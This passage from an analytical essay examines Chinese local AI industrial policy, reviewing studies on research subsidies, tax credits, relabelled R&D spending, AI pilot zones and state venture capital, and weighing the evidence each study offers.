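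Some of these targets were unrealistic. The Nesta essay gives the example of Sichuan, whose target for its core AI industry was double Beijing's, although Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. Khanal and colleagues instead list 2020 targets of 112 billion yuan for Beijing and 50 billion for Sichuan. They calculated Beijing's figure back from a later year's, so the two comparisons probably use different Beijing targets.

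An analysis quoted by Nesta found similar behaviour in the financing of Made in China 2025, the plan for advanced manufacturing. Local authorities tended to overstate the size of their funds to signal compliance with central policy, which is what one would expect if announcements themselves help officials' careers. Adding up local AI funds from press releases will therefore exaggerate how much China spends on AI.

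### Experiment and duplication

The case for local competition is based on how little officials in Beijing can know about a new technology. Nesta points out that Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the national plan existed. The central government could therefore learn from them. If 20 cities try different approaches, most can fail without much harm to the country, as long as officials notice which ones are failing and stop them.

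Some local governments do stop supporting an industry. Zheng Lichen, Dai Hongwei and Wang Jianing (2024), in *产业政策优化、地方经济竞争与官员的“理性选择”*, used the annual work reports of 254 city governments from 2008 to 2018 to track which industries each one supported. Officials kept trying new policies and dropping those that worked badly. Cities that did this grew faster, and the policies they kept raised innovation in the industries concerned. The three economists compare the process to selection in a market. But work reports record what a government says it supports, and a policy can disappear from the text while the subsidies continue.

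Wang Hai and Yin Junya (2021), in *地方产业政策与行业创新发展*, find that provincial policies for new-energy cars increased innovation, mainly by strengthening market competition and making it easier for firms to raise money. A city that protects its local champion would lose the benefit of competition.

The case against this competition is that cities copy each other. Fang and colleagues found that the lists of industries supported by cities in the same province had become much more alike. Cities with more similar policies also did a larger share of their trade within their own borders, which the researchers read as a sign of local protectionism. But this is only a correlation, and cities with similar economies may have less to sell each other anyway.

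Their evidence on imitation is stronger. For each industry, they ranked cities by when they first supported it and compared early and late adopters. Late adopters attracted less new capital, and their new firms were smaller on average. Firms in the industry also gained less revenue and profit from the policy, and in some cases lost. Supporting an industry did bring in new firms. Late adopters may have gained fewer than early adopters, but that difference could be due to chance.

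They offer two explanations for the latecomers' weak results. One is overcapacity, in which too many cities subsidise the same industry and too many firms crowd into it. The other is that latecomers are worse at industrial policy. Latecomers were less likely to pick industries in which they had an advantage, and they relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. The data on latecomers' policies directly support the second explanation, whereas their weak results could come from either.

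If overcapacity is the main problem, Beijing should limit the number of cities that build facilities such as AI data centres, but if the problem is poor choices, a late city could still do well with an AI application that suits its hospitals or factories. Feng Jinmei, Shao Yuhui, Wang Yong and colleagues (2024), in *产业补贴政策的追随行为*, give some support to the second, more hopeful view. They find that cities raise their support for an industry to match a leading city nearby, partly because the officials know each other. This does harm on average, but the results are considerably better when the follower resembles the leader or the industry suits local conditions.

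Chen contributes to this debate mainly by explaining why local governments act as they do. A 2022 article she wrote with Chulu, on Tsinghua University's list of her publications, is about a "quasi-market role of government", a phrase that fits better with the case for competition. Her 2024 study of nuclear power likewise treats market competition as one way to coordinate an industry, alongside administrative orders. The statistical case against duplication comes from Fang, Feng and their colleagues, and neither group studied AI on its own.

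## What state support achieves and what it distorts

Cities that compete hard for AI firms can still get little extra research for their money, because much depends on what the firms would have done anyway. Suppose a company plans to spend 10 million yuan of its own on research and then receives a subsidy of 3 million. If it still spends its own 10 million, total research spending rises to 13 million. If it cuts its own spending to 7 million, the total stays at 10 million and public money has replaced some of the company's, which economists call crowding out. A subsidy can also lead a company to spend more of its own money than it had planned, by making a risky project worth trying.

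### Research subsidies

In *政府研发补贴会促进企业创新吗*, Chen and Wenhui Yang (2016) tested whether government research subsidies crowd out companies' own research spending. They found that Chinese listed companies with a subsidy spent on average 21.43 million yuan more of their own money on research from 2010 to 2012 than comparable companies without one. This suggests that subsidies attracted private spending instead of replacing it.

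Comparable companies are hard to find because subsidies went mainly to Chinese-owned companies that had more managerial autonomy, more employees and fewer years on the stock market, and that were already doing research. Such companies would probably outspend the others even without subsidies. Chen and Yang therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated from each company's characteristics how likely it was to get a subsidy, then compared subsidised companies with unsubsidised ones that had been about equally likely to get one.

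Matching can only correct for differences recorded in the data. If officials chose a company because its engineers had an unusually promising project, part of the 21.43 million yuan is due to the project rather than the subsidy. The figure is also per company, not per yuan of subsidy, so it would be an excellent return on a grant of 5 million yuan but a poor one on a grant of 100 million.

In *政府创新补贴对中国企业创新的激励效应*, Zhang Jie uses innovation survey data from 2008 to 2014 and finds that subsidies below a certain size crowded out companies' own spending, and only larger ones increased it. This pattern held for private companies, but subsidies had no significant effect on other types. Zhang's result is compatible with Chen and Yang's, since the average effect can be positive even if many small grants achieved nothing. For AI, it suggests that a city which spreads its money thinly over many start-ups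 may get less research than one that backs a few, though officials would need to know which ones to back.

The effect of subsidies also depends on a company's age. Yu Dianfan and Wang Jiaxi (2022), in *政府补贴对不同生命周期企业创新的影响研究*, studied listed companies from 2010 to 2017 and found that subsidies raised innovation in growing companies but had no significant positive effect in mature or declining ones. They recommend phasing out non-research subsidies once a company matures, which would be politically awkward for a city whose biggest employers are mature companies.

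### Tax credits

Tax relief for research leaves the choice of project to the company. Chen and Yang (2019), in *R&D tax credits and firm innovation*, studied listed companies over the same three years and found that the credits significantly increased both their innovation inputs and outputs. The rise in inputs counts against complete crowding out, in which the relief only rewards research that companies would have done anyway. Partial crowding out remains possible, because the state may have given up more in tax than it gained in research.

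The benefit was clear only for manufacturers and large companies. Chen and Yang did not study AI start-ups, but a small software company falls outside both groups, and if it makes no profit, it has no profits tax to reduce. Tax credits therefore seem better suited to established companies adopting AI than to young companies developing it.

A company's chances of getting the credit also depended on where it was based. Companies benefited more where local government was more transparent, markets were more developed and industrial policy favored them. Weak local finances hindered the tax policy. The effect of this national tax rule therefore depends partly on the local governments that apply it.

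Both studies end five years before the 2017 AI plan and cover only listed companies. They also examine each kind of support separately, whereas an AI company in an ambitious city may receive both. Wang Guijun and Zhang Hui, in *促进企业创新的产业政策选择*, studied the combination in listed companies from 2011 to 2018 and found that it lowered innovation. They give two reasons. Companies know their own abilities better than officials do, so weak ones can pass for strong ones. Companies also put effort into winning support that they could have put into research. Both kinds of support worked better where competition was fiercer, apparently because companies used their research money more efficiently.

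### Research that exists on paper

All these studies rely on what companies report, and state support gives companies a reason to report more. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen and his colleagues examine a policy that cuts a company's tax substantially once its research spending passes a threshold. They estimate that 24.2 per cent of the reported research was other spending under a new label. The rest was real, and they calculate that productivity rises by 9 per cent when real research doubles. The policy can still be worthwhile despite the relabelling, but anyone who takes the reported figures at face value will overrate it.

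Companies also adapt their plans to what officials reward. In *科技创新政策绩效为何被扭曲*, Cheng Hong and Zhong Guangyao (2018) found from a survey of Chinese companies that some filed extra non-invention patents, which are less demanding, or set up projects to match government programmes, to look more capable than they were. This weakened the effect of the subsidies. Cheng and Zhong attribute the behaviour mainly to officials wanting results soon when research takes years. They suggest judging applicants partly on new products, and paying after the work is done.

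### The government as a quasi-market

Arguments over industrial policy in China often go no further than whether it works at all. In *如何走出讨论产业政策的窠臼*, an introduction to a set of review articles, Geng Shu (2019) complains that the 2016 debate between Lin and Zhang had this problem, even though the record plainly contains both successes and failures. Chen had already published an answer of sorts with Buhe Chulu (the "Bu" of the 2021 article on new infrastructure) before The Paper interviewed her about industrial policy disputes.

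Chen and Chulu (2023), in *Complementary institutions of industrial policy*, follow Chinese industrial policy through four stages and four industries: light industry, cars, mobile telecoms and online platforms. They conclude that the government was inefficient, and sometimes failed outright, when it tried to choose winning companies, but did better at shaping markets and changing the structure of the economy. These findings support both Zhang's argument in the 2016 debate that officials are poor at picking winners and Lin's that the state can help new industries to form.

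Chen and Chulu then argue that industrial policy needs supporting institutions to succeed. Where markets are still imperfect, they say, the government can act as a "quasi-market" by providing institutions that are autonomous, competitive and inclusive. These let people try things, discover what works and learn from each other, as they would in a well-functioning market.

By inference from their argument, autonomy in AI would mean that cities and companies may try approaches that Beijing did not specify. Competition would mean that a city does not shield its local champion from better products made elsewhere. Inclusion would mean that an unknown private company can get computing power and public contracts on the same terms as a state-owned one. Many cities probably meet the first condition but fail the other two, given the signs of local protectionism that Fang and his colleagues found.

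The argument's weak point is its evidence. Four industry histories cannot show how those industries would have developed without the policies, and economy-wide success is especially hard to separate from China's general growth. *分类施策* (Sun Zao and Jiang Yangyang, 2024), a statistical study of smart technology in industry, does give the argument some support. It finds that research funding did relatively little to spread the technology, while policies that raised demand for smart products or improved conditions for innovation, for instance by protecting companies' inventions, did more. AI Plus is also closer to shaping a market in this way than to funding research.

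### What the AI pilot zones did for companies

Economists often study the national AI pilot zones because the science ministry set them up in different cities at different times, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. If a performance measure rises by 3 points in cities with a zone and by 2 points in cities without one, the zone's estimated effect is the difference, 1 point. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the zones.

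Ji Dingyun, Liu Shuyu and Ma Xinxiao (2026), in *人工智能何以赋能做强做优做大实体经济*, apply the method to capacity utilisation. They measure this as a company's actual revenue as a percentage of the revenue they estimate it could earn with the same assets and workforce if it performed as well as the best. Their data contain 40,409 yearly observations of listed non-financial companies from 2010 to 2024. A pilot zone raised capacity utilisation by 0.72 percentage points from an average of 69.4 per cent, a relative gain of about 1.04 per cent.

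That effect is small, about a tenth of the standard deviation between observations. Private companies gained 1.12 points, while state-owned companies gained 0.26, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies gained 1.56 points in provinces with more developed markets and 0.56 elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with Chen and Chulu's emphasis on competition, although Ji and her colleagues were not testing that idea.

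Even the small effect is less certain than it looks. Ji and her colleagues count a company as being in a zone if its registered address is there, even if its factories are elsewhere. They calculate the margin of error as if companies were independent, although the ministry chose cities and all the companies in a city share its booms and slumps. They also use location in a zone as their measure of AI, so other changes in those cities could have produced the same result.

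Their paper also gives an example of a company that bought AI without benefiting from it. A glass manufacturer in Longkou, Shandong province, spent 20 to 30 million yuan per production line on AI inspection cameras, which would presumably count towards an adoption target. But reflections from the glass pushed the error rate above 12 per cent, and the company ended up doing more manual inspection than before.

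Luo Yaping and Wu Jianxian (2026) compare whole cities in *人工智能政策何以赋能新质生产力* and get a larger figure. They find that the zones raised "new quality productive forces", an official term for production driven by advanced technology, by at least 5.84 per cent. But their index combines workers, equipment, technology, organisation and data, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. If a zone leads to new data facilities, the index may rise before any company produces more.

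New companies would be a more tangible result. *国家新一代人工智能创新发展试验区对未来产业企业进入的影响* (Tian Caihong, Li Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the zones affect the entry of companies into future industries. Many Chinese AI companies have closed, and these closures have to be weighed against new entries.

### Strong cities, overlapping policies and patents

The ministry started with cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, then moved on to Chengdu and Xi'an in 2020 and Suzhou and Changsha in 2021. These are large cities with good universities or strong technology companies. Difference-in-differences controls for any advantage that stays constant, but not for one that grows over time.

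Researchers usually check for this by testing whether the two groups followed parallel trends before the policy, and Ji and her colleagues found that they did. But ChatGPT appeared after the ministry had designated its last zone, and the boom that followed would have favoured cities with laboratories and engineers whatever the ministry had done. Researchers cannot detect that advantage in trends from before 2019. Ji and her colleagues find that the effect of the zones grew over time, but a slow-working policy and the boom would both produce that pattern.

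Selection is easy to see in *未来产业政策与人工智能发展* (Li Yan and Sun Xianzhen, 2026), which studies local policies for "future industries", including AI, in 284 cities from 2009 to 2023. Cities that adopted such a policy had on average more than twelve times as many AI companies as those that did not. Suppose one city has 1,200 AI companies and another has 100, and a boom increases both numbers by half with no help from policy. The first city gains 600 companies and the second gains 50, so anyone who simply compared the gains would wrongly attribute 550 companies to the policy.

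Li and Sun count companies, so their positive result is open to this objection. They partly answer it by showing that the effect was clearest in cities where AI was less developed. Another weakness is that they identify AI companies by words such as "chips" and "sensors" in their registered line of business, and a company can add a fashionable word to its registration without changing what it does.

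Overlapping policies cause a different problem, because a company covered by two schemes may have its progress credited to each of them. *创新型产业集群政策与企业数字创新* (Pang Mingchuan, Wu Qiwei and Li Shuying, 2026) studies another national pilot scheme, for innovative industrial clusters. Using the same general method on listed companies from 2010 to 2023, it concludes that the scheme increased digital innovation. Many of these companies must also appear in the study of AI zones. Li and Sun account for one such overlap, with a national broadband programme. Ji and her colleagues report several checks on their result, but none removes the influence of other policies.

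Li Lixing, an economist at Peking University, found that AI patent filings by local companies rose by 23.6 per cent on average after local governments issued policies to bring companies, universities and research institutes together on AI (PKU BiMBA, *AI and Industrial Policy*, 2024). Some of that rise may come from companies filing patents to impress officials, a practice Cheng and Zhong found. Counting only invention patents would reduce this problem, but it still wouldn't show whether the filings led to products. Li also warns that AI adoption and company growth may be linked because companies that were already going to grow are the ones that adopt AI. His early results also suggest that carrying out an AI policy achieves more than announcing one.

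### Rushing in and out together

State support can crowd out investors as well as companies. Yuan Randong (2025), a policy researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues in *风投业如何助力中国人工智能产业实现更好发展* that state money has come to dominate Chinese venture capital and is discouraging private investors. State-linked investors supplied 77.8 per cent of the money committed to new yuan funds in 2023 and 81.2 per cent in the first half of 2024. Private investors often wait to see where the government puts its money. State fund managers are assessed over short periods and prefer safe, mature companies because a failed investment can damage their careers.

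Yuan says the result is that everyone rushes into a fashionable field together and then rushes out (一哄而上, 一哄而散). This happened with computer vision and driverless cars between 2016 and 2018, and again with generative AI. Between the release of ChatGPT and late July 2024, about 878,000 AI-related companies registered in China. By then, 78,612 of them, about 9 per cent, had closed or had an irregular status in the company register. Yuan thinks much of the money behind them was wasted.

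The closures are less alarming than they sound. Yuan doesn't compare them with closures of new companies in other industries, where many also fail early. "AI-related" is also a very loose category, since the industry ministry counted only a little over 6,000 AI companies in 2025. If Chen and Chulu are right that industrial policy works through trial and error, some failures are a sign that it is working. The waste is greater when hundreds of companies fail at the same thing, because nobody learns anything new from the later failures.

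The evidence for crowding out is also mixed. A rising state share could mean that public money drove private investors away, or that they left for other reasons. Yuan mentions several, including tighter rules on bank investment products, uncertainty over stock market listings and fears about the legal protection of private business. The total raised by funds fell by 38 per cent in the first half of 2024. If the figures for the state's share cover the same funds, state money fell too, by about a third. This is better evidence for the complaint that state and private investors retreat together than for the idea that state money pushed private investors out.

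Yuan accepts that the state is needed where markets fail. He would have it pay for computing platforms, shared data and basic software, and leave most applications to private investors. This division of labour is close to Chen and Chulu's conclusion that the state is better at building markets than at choosing companies. Yuan also wants fund managers to be assessed over five to ten years and excused for honest mistakes, and he proposes a special fund for projects that most experts doubt. His example of such a project is DeepSeek, which never took money from venture capital firms.

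### How large the industry has become

China's industry ministry expected the core AI industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to figures cited by Ji and colleagues. That is three times the 2017 plan's target for that year and already above its target for 2030, if the ministry still counts the same activities as core.

The size of the industry does not show how much of this growth industrial policy caused. Private money and talent, and the boom that followed ChatGPT, may account for much of it. Measuring the policy's effect would require knowing how large the industry would have become without it, and there is no untreated group to compare with a whole country.
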